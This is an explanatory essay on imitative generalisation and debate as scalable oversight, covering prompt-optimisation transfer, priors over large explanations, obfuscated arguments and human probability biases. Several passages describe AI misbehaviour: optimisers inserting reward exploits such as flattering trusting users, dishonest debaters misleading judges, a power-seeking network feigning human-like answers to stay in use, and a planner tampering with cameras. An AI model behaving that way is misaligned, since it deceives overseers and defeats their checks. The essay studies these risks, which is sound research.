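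A model trained to write prompts for one model seems to help similar models more than dissimilar ones. *RLPE* (2026) trained a prompt writer for gpt-oss-20b, whose score on a set of puzzles rose by 16.8 points. The same prompt writer raised the score of a larger model in the same family by 12.3 points. For four models outside the family, the average effect ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.4.

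*APO-DD* (2026) suggests that advice about a task carries over between models better than formatting fitted to one model. Its system separates tangled conversations in a group chat, and it optimised both the task instructions and the format of the chat. The new instructions included advice such as checking who had spoken to whom before. When the researchers switched to a different model, the new instructions still helped, but the new formats mostly made results worse than before optimisation. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) also found that useful advice carried over. Its method wrote prompts for answering questions about images, each for one of three models. On a fourth model, these prompts worked better than one that a rival method had tuned on that model, though the prompt its own method wrote for the fourth model worked best.

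Moving to a new task is usually harder. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) tried prompts from four language tasks on each other's tasks and found that they were specialised to the task they came from. Several passed a test of following detailed instructions, but only because its scoring was lenient. In a game environment, *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) found that prompts from tasks with many steps transferred best, because their advice on getting unstuck and coordinating actions was useful everywhere. This matters for imitative generalisation because D* may differ from D in kind, and an explanation that only describes how to do well on D would be no use on D*. None of these tests used human readers, who differ from language models much more than language models differ from one another.

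### The missing plausibility score

Prompt optimisation carries out one part of Christiano's proposal, the search for a readable text that scores well when a reader acts on it. None of these systems scores a text by how plausible people find it. Biddulph and Carroll's optimisers were instructed to prefer shorter prompts when all else was equal, which amounts to a weak simplicity prior. The optimisers' own tendencies also had some influence, as they seemed to avoid suggesting exploits until the researchers asked for them. Asking raised the reward on the exam questions by 0.06. Ellis's model of the Number Game has the closest thing to a human plausibility score, a prior over English sentences that came from people's ratings, but each sentence described only a simple rule.

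Penalising unwanted instructions during the search is better than deleting them at the end. Once an instruction to flatter trusting users raises the score, the optimiser's later revisions build on it. Deleting it afterwards may leave a worse prompt than the search would have produced if such instructions had been penalised from the start.

A plausibility score would not have prevented every exploit, however. The wrong answers that earned rewards act like mistakes in the labels. Each one is much stronger evidence for the black-square rule than for an honest one, so a handful can outweigh the human prior. The black-square rule correctly describes how the task rewarded answers. People would delete it because they do not want a model that behaves that way, not because they find the rule implausible.

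## Judging an explanation too large for one person to read

Scoring a library-sized Z is harder than using it because the score depends on every claim and on how the claims relate to one another. A mistake about tomatoes won't mislead someone labelling huskies, but it still makes the library as a whole false.

### A thousand claims at 99%

Suppose that Z consists of 1,000 claims and that people consider each one 99% likely. The most direct reading of Prior(Z) is the probability that all the claims are true. If they are independent, this is

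0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%

If the claims are either all true or all false, perhaps because they all restate one fact, the probability that they are all true is still 99%. The natural logarithms of the two priors are −10.05 and −0.01, a difference of 10.04. In the husky example, each photograph favoured the snow rule by 0.0204, so it would take about 490 photographs to make up that difference.

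Judging each claim separately does little to narrow this range. The probability that all the claims are true is at most that of the least likely claim, and at least 1 minus the sum of the claims' chances of being false. For ten claims at 99% each, it is therefore between 90% and 99%, but for 1,000 such claims it could be anywhere from 0 to 99%. If the 1,000 claims were ten independent facts, each worded in a hundred ways, it would be about 90%.

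Asking people only to compare two versions of Z, as Barnes suggested, does not remove the need to know how the claims are related. Suppose the new version replaces one claim, c, with another, c′, and write R for the rest of Z. Then

P(new Z) / P(old Z) = P(c′ | R) / P(c | R)

The probability of R cancels, but R remains as a condition. To compare the two versions, a person has to know which of the other 999 claims affect this one. That would be manageable if only a few did.

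### From huskies to ripe tomatoes

Irving argues in the post *Learning the smooth prior* (2022, with contributions from Shah and Hubinger) that there may be no such handful. Irving imagines Z as a model that generates a series of statements. The first describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf. In the next few, "large" becomes "big", and "resembling" becomes "closely related to". The wording keeps changing in small steps until the model generates the statement that tomatoes are usually red.

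Suppose each statement is 90% likely to be true. The probability that any group of the husky statements are all true is also about 90%, because they mean nearly the same thing. Adding the statement about tomatoes lowers that probability to about 81%, because it is almost independent of the others. The statements in between are harder to handle, because each is closely related to its neighbours and a little less closely to its neighbours' neighbours.

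Language models can produce sequences like this. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues represented sentences as points in a continuous space and moved from one to another in small steps. The sentences along the way were almost always grammatical, and nearby ones often shared a topic. Because the steps can be very small, a statement can be closely related to tens or hundreds of others, and the number it depends on has no small limit n. Sorting the statements into separate groups does not work either, because some statements fall between two groups and are related to both.

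One of Bowman's sequences went straight from "i can't do it" to "i can do it". These statements can't both be true, so if a model generated both as parts of Z, the prior would be zero. Irving suggests attaching a probability to each statement so that Z can express uncertainty, but people would then have to judge those probabilities as well.

Even when statements depend on each other in a very simple way, estimating the probability that all of them are true takes more precision than people have. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first of 1,000 statements is 90% likely and each of the others depends only on the one before. If each is 99.9% likely given its predecessor, the probability that all of them are true is 33%. If each is 99.99% likely, it is 81%. Few people could tell which of the two figures is right for two sentences that differ by a word.

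### Judging a few claims at a time

People do form opinions of whole books. Irving thinks they do this largely by framing the argument in terms of a few statements whose connections are simple enough to think through. This suggests what he calls the n-way assumption, that P(Z) can be computed from people's probabilities for every set of n claims. It holds for the Gaussian processes described earlier, where n is 2, because the kernel specifies only how pairs of values vary together. Irving does not know how the computation would work for statements.

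The assumption is false if taken literally. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows this with a four-sided die, and the table gives a version of its example. Each claim is that the roll is one of two numbers.

| Claims about the roll | Each claim | Any two claims | All three claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| {1,2}, {1,3}, {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |

A roll of 1 makes all three claims in the top row true, but no roll makes all three claims in the bottom row true. Someone who judged the claims one at a time and in pairs would get the same answers for both rows.

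Judging more claims at a time leaves the same problem for larger sets of claims. For example, eleven claims can be related so that any ten behave like independent coin flips. All eleven are true with probability 1/1,024 if the number of true claims is always odd, but they are never all true if that number is always even. A person who could judge at most ten claims at once could not tell the two cases apart.

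A dishonest debater could exploit this by citing the pairwise figures in the bottom row as evidence that the three claims might all be true. *Notes on Learning the Prior* considers two fixes. Designers could block arguments that rely on the n-way assumption where it fails, or they could show that every such argument has a fairly simple rebuttal. For the die, the rebuttal is that no number appears in all three claims. Either fix requires knowing which patterns of dependence violate the assumption, and nobody has classified them.

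Shah worried that a sufficiently intelligent system would eventually find a false argument that exploits any gap in the assumption. He suggested that a slightly wrong prior might not matter, or that n could grow as systems become more capable. Irving replied that not every approximation can be exploited. Computers round their numbers, for example, but in a numerically stable calculation the error stays within a known bound whatever the inputs. If something similar holds for the n-way assumption, a fixed margin of safety would be enough, however intelligent the system.

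Irving was not sure that the scheme works at all. He later said that the loss must be small enough to be safe. In these terms, that loss is whatever a model knows that n-way probabilities don't capture.

### Splitting the explanation in a debate

Shah thought ordinary debate could supply the estimate. In his example, one debater says P(Z) is 10^−30, because the first half of Z has a probability of 10^−13 and the second half, given the first, has a probability of 10^−17. The other debater says the second half's probability, given the first, is 10^−11. They then split the second half in the same way and continue until they disagree about a single sentence, such as "a husky is a type of dog". Ten splits can narrow 1,024 sentences to one, and thirty can do the same for a billion.

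The person judging the debate must then decide how probable the sentence is, given everything else in Z. One debater might say that it is 99% likely and that nothing else in Z changes that probability. If another passage does change it, the opponent can quote that passage. But if the evidence against the sentence consists of slight hints in thousands of places, the opponent can't show it with a short quotation.

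Irving objected that if the judge looks at only one or two statements at the end, the procedure implicitly makes the 2-way assumption. Shah saw the rest of Z as an external source that debaters may quote, as in any other debate, so a problem here should also affect debate on ordinary questions. Irving answered that people may be able to judge debates on some questions but not others. Neither could say what the transcript of a debate about P(Z) would look like, which Irving took as some evidence that a workable procedure might not exist.

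Debaters can also mislead by their choice of claims. Ten paraphrases of a claim that is 90% likely have about a 90% chance of all being true, but a debater who persuades the judge to treat them as independent can lower that estimate to 35%. Debaters can also spread an error across many estimates. If a debater overstates each of 1,000 conditional probabilities by 1%, the product is about 21,000 times too high, but no single figure looks wrong, so the opponent has nothing to attack.

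### Consistency across debates

A debate follows only one path through Z, so a debater can give inconsistent answers in separate debates. Suppose there are a thousand rival accounts of how a disease spreads, each only slightly different from the next. Only one can be right, so their probabilities can add up to at most 1. If a debater gives 5% to whichever account is under discussion, the probabilities add up to 50, but each debate looks reasonable on its own. Irving calls this lying "via normalization". He expects that a working version of Christiano's scheme would have to sample from the whole range of statements and lower the probabilities when their total is too high. In this example, sampling a few dozen accounts at random would reveal the problem.

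Irving takes another example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who says that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply is elastic (responds strongly to price), while higher minimum wages make sense only if it is inelastic. An AI system might recommend stimulus to one person and higher minimum wages to another without either person noticing the conflict. Cross-examination, which lets a debater question separate copies of its opponent, catches such contradictions only within a single debate.

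Hubinger proposed also letting debaters cite how their opponent would have answered a different question before the current debate began. This would expose the conflict over elasticity, because two answers are enough to show it. It would not help with an inconsistency spread over too many answers to present to a person.

### False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes described another weakness of debate, the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break a question into parts so that both sides know one part is wrong but neither can tell which.

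The standard example is a large number x that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows x is not prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. A dishonest debater claims x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows at least one range contains a factor but can only guess which. The dishonest debater then divides the range the opponent picks into ten smaller ones, and so on, until the judge looks at a tiny range that almost certainly contains no factor. Obfuscation also arose in Barnes's experiments with human debaters.

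Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the opponent's task. Their procedure has a prover, Alice, and an estimator, Bob, both AI systems:

1. Alice answers a question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. Alice divides the current claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
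4. Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicts the direction in which Bob's new probabilities disagree with his earlier one, and loses if she gets it wrong.
5. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round.
6. After the last round, a person's judgment of the remaining claim replaces Bob's estimate.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, he can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he will be off by about 1 point. The reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little from obfuscation.

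### What the protocol proves and assumes

The main theorem shows that an honest Alice can secure a certain minimum reward if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable (defined below). It also shows that for any dishonest strategy she uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to that minimum times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore answers almost all questions correctly in a suitable equilibrium. The researchers have since corrected an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

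Bob needs only a limited amount of computation beyond Alice's, but the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide a large question over many steps, each with only a few subclaims. The proof constructs Bob using a procedure that requires the true answers at every step. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training still has to find him.

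An argument is ρ-stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. The conclusion would be false only if at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, were wrong. The argument is therefore stable with ρ = 4, whether there are 99 studies or 9,999.

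A conjunction is far less stable, because one false part makes it false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a conjunction of n true claims has ρ = n, so the claim that all 1,000 statements in Z are true would have ρ = 1,000. The paper is not about priors, but its result also seems to apply to Shah's way of estimating P(Z). His estimate for the whole is reliable only if the estimates for both halves are, so each split is a conjunction of two claims, with ρ = 2.

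In their protocol, Alice divides a claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob wins if he can show that her argument is more sensitive than the rules allow. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. If her conclusion is false, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ, so over d rounds he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. For majorities with ρ = 4, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her in three rounds, even if each majority covers 99 subclaims, so the full tree has nearly a million endpoints.

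For a Z of 1,024 sentences split in half ten times, the guarantee is 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, which is no better than checking one sentence at random. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about the subclaims only by asking for human judgments. An opponent who knows which sentence is wrong can still lead the judge to it in ten steps, so the result matters for errors that neither side can locate.

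Li and colleagues improved on the 2025 guarantees in other respects. Their guarantees hold for every question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The class of arguments the protocol can handle is unchanged.

### Whether the prior has a stable argument

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the theory but said it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She pointed out that stability excludes conjunctions and proofs in which every step must be correct, and she did not think the protocol solved her original examples. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), the protocol gives no answer when no stable argument exists. Giving no answer is safe, but a protocol that rejects most honest estimates of P(Z) would be of little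 use for choosing among explanations.

An argument can be made stable if enough independent evidence supports each claim that people judge. Brown-Cohen and Irving adapt John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts, in which several copies of each part take a majority vote. A claim in Z might have five independent lines of support, so that a mistake in one would not matter. But people would have to recognise that the lines are independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge could do this even for three pieces of evidence. Checking pairs is not enough, because in the die example, any two claims in either row of the table are independent, but the three together are not.

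Barnes is more hopeful about cases where debaters have a quick way to tell which part of an argument is wrong. A mathematician can often see that a proposed lemma is false without checking its proof, by using concepts that would take a long time to explain. If a protocol could distinguish such cases from obfuscated ones, it could accept some long and fragile arguments. A model might similarly be able to identify which sentence in Z is false but not easily explain why.

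### Debate in practice

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. The models answered multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long, and larger models served as the final judge. The trained models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play, and did not learn to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou conclude that training may not find the strategies the theory recommends. But their models had only a billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so more capable models might do better.

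Experiments with simpler forms of debate are more encouraging, but according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most positive findings come from experiments that deny the judge access to the reference material. This makes them a weak guide to many tasks, though a person judging a Z too long to read would also lack that access. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods across four games, in which debate did best but every method became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger.

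*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied judges who began with beliefs of their own. The difference it found between humans and weaker models matters for Christiano's scheme, which relies on networks to imitate people's judgments. A network that copies people's first impressions might not copy how they change their minds. The leading AI companies do not seem to use such methods yet, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of one in production.

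### What people say when asked for a probability

All these procedures end with a person judging one or two claims. One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people systematically rated gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. Irving replied that debate is a shortcut through a huge number of human judgments. If those judgments are biased, the result could be wrong even without the shortcut.

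Psychologists have found several such biases, including some that concern conjunctions. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described to students a woman called Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. The added detail makes the description less probable but a better match for Linda. Similarly, a search that maximises how plausible people find Z could raise the score by adding details that fit their expectations.

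People also overestimate the chance that many likely claims are all true. Maya Bar-Hillel found in 1973 that people tended to prefer betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, with the marble replaced after each draw, to betting on one red marble from a bag that was half red. The seven-draw bet wins only 48% of the time. Someone who makes this mistake with seven draws is unlikely to see that 1,000 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, are almost certainly not all true.

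People's probability estimates also depend on how a question is divided. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. Unpacking a claim into parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. Steven Sloman and colleagues later found that unpacking a category into unusual examples can instead lower the estimate. A debater who wants Z to seem improbable could therefore list the most familiar ways it might be false, and an opponent could mention only obscure ones.

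### What better questions can correct

Formal elicitation methods, or procedures for obtaining probabilities from people, address some of these errors. A scoring rule gives people a reason to report what they believe. The Brier score, for example, assigns a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 otherwise. Someone who believes a claim is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for saying 90%. The rule discourages exaggeration, but it does not make the belief accurate. It also requires someone to find out later whether the claim was true, which may never happen for a claim about what a model is computing.

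Roger Cooke's method tests experts on questions whose answers the organisers already know, then gives more weight to those whose probabilities were accurate and informative. The Sheffield method has experts record their own judgments before a facilitator leads a discussion, so the first speaker has less influence on the others. These procedures can reduce the effects of overconfidence and group pressure. But skill on the test questions may not carry over to the claims in Z, particularly if those claims concern things nobody has been able to check.

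Another method is to ask about frequencies. Far fewer people commit the conjunction fallacy when asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. This method is harder to apply to Z because there is no obvious group of 100 similar explanations to count.

Pairwise comparison removes errors that affect both explanations equally. A person who overstates every prior by a factor of ten will still get the ratio between two of them right. Pairwise comparison does not remove the conjunction fallacy, since the question about Linda was itself a comparison, but a computer can correct it by enforcing a rule of logic, without asking anyone. If one version of Z contains everything in another and adds more, it cannot be more probable. The computer can also require that the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.

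Such rules remove contradictions, but many sets of probabilities obey them, including some that no sensible person would accept. They also don't rank most pairs of rival explanations, because neither contains the other. The dog rule and the snow rule are different claims about huskies, so if someone added a few vivid details to make the snow rule sound more plausible, no rule of probability would show that people had been misled.

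## When people find the wrong explanation plausible

People can misjudge even an explanation short enough to read in a minute, finding a true one far-fetched or a false one obvious. If their judgment is sound, a machine that learns to answer as they would may still arrive at those answers differently, or may have information that they lack.

### How much evidence people want before accepting a second cause

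In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease always causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one each. When the students did not know how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease more satisfying than the pair. That is a sensible guess, because if each disease affects one alien in 15 and the diseases are independent, only one alien in 225 should have a given pair.

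Another 144 students learned how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, and 610 and 620 had the other two, so about 504 should have the pair. That is ten times as many as have the single disease, yet 39% of the students who saw these figures chose the single disease. Across all eight versions, the answers fitted a Bayesian calculation in which people used the frequencies roughly correctly but started out treating the single disease as four times as likely as the pair, so the pair had to be about four times as common before the students split evenly.

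Ignorance of probability does not explain this, since 69% of the students correctly solved a similar problem on the next page. Lombrozo then told another group how many aliens had each pair of diseases. In this version the pair was one and a half times as common as the single disease. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% of those who had to work out the figure themselves.

A large data set can outweigh a factor of four, and in the husky example 68 photographs would be enough. But an accurate explanation of complicated data may need many causes. If each extra cause carried the same undeserved penalty, which Lombrozo did not test, ten extra causes would make a true explanation seem about a million times less plausible than it should.

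### When the preference is reasonable

Suppose that an antique clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs (A) cause both problems, worn gears (B) make a clock run slow, and a winding malfunction (C) makes it skip hours. If each fault occurs independently with probability p, then

P(A) / P(B and C) = p / p² = 1/p

This is always greater than 1, so A is always the better bet. But "A" leaves open whether the clock has the other faults as well. If each explanation also rules out the faults it does not mention, the ratio becomes

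P(A only) / P(B and C only) = p(1 − p)² / p²(1 − p) = (1 − p)/p

When 20% of clocks have each fault, A alone is four times as probable as the other two faults occurring together. When 80% have each fault, A alone is a quarter as probable, because few clocks have just one fault.

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo used such cases in *Inside Ockham's Razor* to find out which comparison people make. The explanations in their studies explicitly ruled out the other faults, so the second formula applied. Across three studies with 982 participants, people tended to ignore the absent causes, which biased them towards the simpler explanation. The bias shrank when the absences were harder to overlook, for example when the scenario described them as causes with effects of their own.

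Preferring one cause is therefore reasonable when causes are rare and independent, as serious faults and diseases often are. People also do this when causes are common, though not in every situation. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, Liquin and Lombrozo tested 544 adults and found that the strength of the preference depended on how the causes and effects were connected.

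The preference for simple explanations may not belong in the prior. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* reports that when people estimated the prior probabilities of such explanations directly, their arithmetic errors favoured the complex one. Their judgments after seeing the evidence were sometimes biased towards the simple explanation, but this bias disappeared when the researchers described the complex explanation in a way that was easier to take in, or when people had seen several similar problems. On this account, people prefer what is easy to process, and the number of causes matters only because a longer list is usually harder to follow. *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* presents a theory in which the penalties for complexity can vary with the data, so no fixed prior preference for simple explanations fully reproduces them.

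In Christiano's scheme, the remedy for this bias depends on its cause. If people undervalue complex explanations because they are hard to read, presenting them more clearly will help. But a search could then also raise an explanation's score just by improving its wording.

### A hypothesis that experts had relied on

Specialists can also share a mistaken expectation. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time of at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that this is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow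 and Bill Gasarch, explains that the new algorithm replaces cn with an exponent of the order of

n × log log n / √(log n)

For large enough n, this is smaller than cn for any value of c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, discovered by one of the company's internal models.

Experts had differed in how strongly they believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces the published personal estimates of the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, who gave the hypothesis a 70% chance of being true and a stronger version only 25%. He gave 80% to P ≠ NP, the unproved claim that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity (2018), considered the remaining 20% for P = NP "nearly 20% too high". In about 2024, Gasarch wrote a note that called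 the Exponential Time Hypothesis "widely believed", along with conjectures about two other problems, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. He published the note in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), after AI had refuted all three. A fourth conjecture that he favoured turned out to be true.

The logarithmic score used earlier for predictors also measures how serious such mistakes are. Someone who gave the hypothesis 70% loses 1.7 bits when it proves false. Someone who gave it 99% loses 6.6 bits, and someone who was certain loses infinitely many and could never change their mind. A proof is strong enough evidence to overcome any of these priors except certainty. Fortnow had not verified the proof himself, but within days he wrote that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. By then OpenAI had released a version that a computer could check, and two researchers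 had posted simpler proofs. Explanations of why a patient is ill or a market fell will rarely come with evidence this decisive.

Many people had long looked for faster algorithms without finding any, and the experts' prior rested partly on this failure. Gasarch's note gives it as a reason to believe the three conjectures, but adds that it is not mathematical evidence. How much the failure should count depends on how hard people looked. Suppose researchers had a 90% chance of finding a fast algorithm if one existed. Their failure then multiplies the odds against its existence by 10. If the chance was only 10%, because few of them thought it worth trying, their failure multiplies the odds by just 1.1.

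Belief in a conjecture can discourage people from looking for counterexamples. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood says that people's belief in the conjecture had probably limited their progress. According to OpenAI, algebraic number theorists knew the ideas behind the disproof well, but it was a surprise that those ideas had consequences for geometry.

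Christiano's scheme may partly solve the problem of implausible truths, because the machine can propose explanations that experts would not have thought worth trying, and people only have to score them. With enough data, a true but surprising explanation will then rank highest, provided that people gave it a prior above zero and the data distinguish it from its rivals.

### Plausible, faithful and true

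False explanations that sound right are harder to deal with. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it describes the process that actually produced a prediction. Neither property makes it true. If a classifier detects snow but its explanation describes wolf-like faces, the explanation is plausible but not faithful. A forecaster who relies on star signs and says so gives a faithful explanation, but the theory behind the forecast is false.

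In imitative generalisation, people make their predictions from Z, so Z is mostly faithful to how they reach those predictions. But Z can still be false, and people can detect this from the data only if Z predicts the answers in D badly. It may be wrong only about the kinds of question found in D*.

Lombrozo describes several studies in which a good story made a claim seem more probable. In one, people rated a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union as more probable when the question said it followed a Soviet invasion of Poland. This is another example of the conjunction fallacy, where the added detail is a reason for the event. Just thinking of possible explanations for an event can make people consider it more likely. Jurors' decisions also depend on whether witnesses testify in random order or in an order that tells a story.

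Accepting an explanation can change how people remember the evidence. In another of Lombrozo's experiments, 108 students watched a series of screens that showed which aliens had each disease, then diagnosed a patient and estimated how common the diseases were. The single disease that causes both symptoms affected 6.7% of the aliens. When having the other two diseases together was twice as common as having the single disease, students who chose the pair estimated the single disease's frequency at 8% on average, while those who chose the single disease estimated it at 19%. When the pair was ten times as common, the estimates were 10% and 29%, although this second difference could be due to chance because so few students were involved. The students did not overestimate the other two diseases in the same way.

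Christiano's scheme partly protects against this error, because D is a fixed record that nobody has to remember. People still have to judge how probable each recorded answer would be if Z were true, and someone who likes Z may overestimate these probabilities.

Presentation also affects how people judge arguments written by AI. Mathematicians who examined the disproof of Erdős's conjecture told Scientific American that it would have been less convincing if people had not cleaned up the AI's work. Editing can make an argument easier to check, which is a good reason to find it more convincing, but the conjecture was just as false before the editing. A system that writes well could make a false argument more convincing in the same way, especially to readers who don't have weeks to examine it.

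### A search selects for mistakes

Ordinary errors of judgment become more serious when a machine searches for whatever people rate most highly. Suppose that people's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of four. Suppose also that all the explanations the machine finds are equally good. The one with the highest rating will then be the one that people overrate most:

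| Explanations compared | Typical overrating of the winner, one judge | Same, average of 100 judges with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 times | 1.2 times |
| 1,000 | 90 times | 1.6 times |
| 1,000,000 | 850 times | 2.0 times |

Averaging many people's judgments works very well here because their errors are independent. It doesn't reduce errors they all share, such as ignoring absent causes or being swayed by a vivid detail. If all 100 judges made the same errors, the last column would be identical to the one before it. Asking people again about new explanations as the search proceeds doesn't help either. That step corrects a network that has misjudged what people would say, but here the network correctly predicts people's mistaken judgments.

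A designer could discount high scores instead. If real differences in plausibility vary as much as people's errors do, then on average half of an explanation's lead is error, and the designer should halve the lead on a logarithmic scale. A lead of 10,000 to 1 would become 100 to 1. Shrinking every score by the same proportion narrows the leads but leaves the same explanation with the highest prior, so the discount changes the choice only when a rival fits the data better. The designer would also need to estimate how large people's errors are. These errors may be larger for the strange explanations that a powerful search finds than for the familiar ones on which researchers measured them.

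Debate is a more active remedy, since an opponent has a reason to point out what the judge has missed. But the opponent must be able to find the flaw and show it to the judge, which obfuscated arguments can prevent.

### Giving the right answers for the wrong reasons

Even if Z* were perfect, the network that answers the questions could still be a problem. Shah credited Christiano's scheme with rewarding networks for generalising as people do, but noted that rewarding a behaviour does not determine why a network produces it.

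A network that wanted power could answer as people would for as long as this kept it in use. Human judgments of Z would not reveal this, because Z does not include the network's motives. They could reveal it only if Z contained the network itself, with notes on its parts, and people could recognise a motive from those notes.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* separates this danger from another, in which a model pleases its trainers by reporting what they would believe instead of what it knows. A model can do this without hidden aims.

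Imitative generalisation does not remove this behaviour. It trains the answering network to report what people would conclude from Z*, and tries to make those conclusions worth reporting. The answers will therefore lack any relevant knowledge that is missing from Z*.

The tampered cameras in *Eliciting latent knowledge* show how this can go wrong. Suppose Z must explain footage of happy people. In one version of Z, a plan made the residents happy. In another, the plan put a screen in front of the camera and played a recording. Both versions predict the same footage. If people find the first version 10,000 times as plausible as the second, the search will choose it, and the answering network will report that all is well. A network trained directly on the same data might have represented the screen.

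People could do better by remembering how the machine chose the plan. Suppose one plan in 10,000 tampers with the camera and always produces footage that looks good, while only one honest plan in 1,000 does. Among the plans whose footage looks good, about one in 11 tampers. The odds against a screen are then 10 to 1 rather than 10,000 to 1, so a few small clues, such as a flicker in the picture or an order for a large screen, could be enough to make a screen the more likely explanation. If D contains such clues, imitative generalisation lets people use them. If it contains none, the true version fits the data no better than the false one, which people's prior still favours.

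### Which human prior should count

People first judged the ratio to be 10,000 to 1, but they would judge it to be 10 to 1 after considering how the planner works. A designer has to decide which judgment the machine should use.

The revealed prior is the easiest to collect, since every choice is evidence about it. In Lombrozo's experiment it favoured the single disease by four to one. Few of the students would probably defend that figure, because most could do the relevant arithmetic and most people who saw its result accepted it. So a machine that learned from people's choices might expect too few causes. Asking for the stated prior would not solve the problem, because people made the opposite error in the studies that asked them for prior probabilities. A machine that learned from those answers might expect too many causes.

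The probabilities people state can also imply things they never considered. If P = NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, so the 20% that Williams gave to P = NP is part of the 30% he gave to the hypothesis being false. If someone with these probabilities learned only that the hypothesis is false, they would have to raise their probability for P = NP from 20% to 20/30, or 67%.

There are reasons to resist that conclusion. Computational Complexity points out that the new algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as Travelling Salesman and is far too slow to speed up every problem of this type. Such a limited advance may have been more likely if P ≠ NP. If it was four times as likely, the probability of P = NP falls to 33%. A person who works through this may change the original estimates, the factor of four, or their opinion about P = NP, and the result is closer to their endorsed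 prior than the numbers they started with.

The endorsed prior is the best target, because the purpose of consulting people is to use their judgment, not to preserve their mistakes. It is also the hardest to observe. Nobody has finished reflecting on everything, so a machine would have to predict what people would conclude if they did. Their conclusions may depend on which arguments they hear first and who presents them, and an AI system that helped them reflect could steer them. People may also reach different conclusions, as the differences between groups in measured priors suggest. Someone would then have to choose whose conclusions to use, or keep several priors and see where their predictions disagree.

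Small amounts of reflection are easier to study. Telling people how many aliens had both diseases was enough to change most of their choices. Researchers could do the same with explanations, showing people what their judgments imply and recording which ones they revise. A network trained on the revised judgments would copy fewer mistakes, though it would still copy the ones people didn't correct.

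### Learning to correct the teacher

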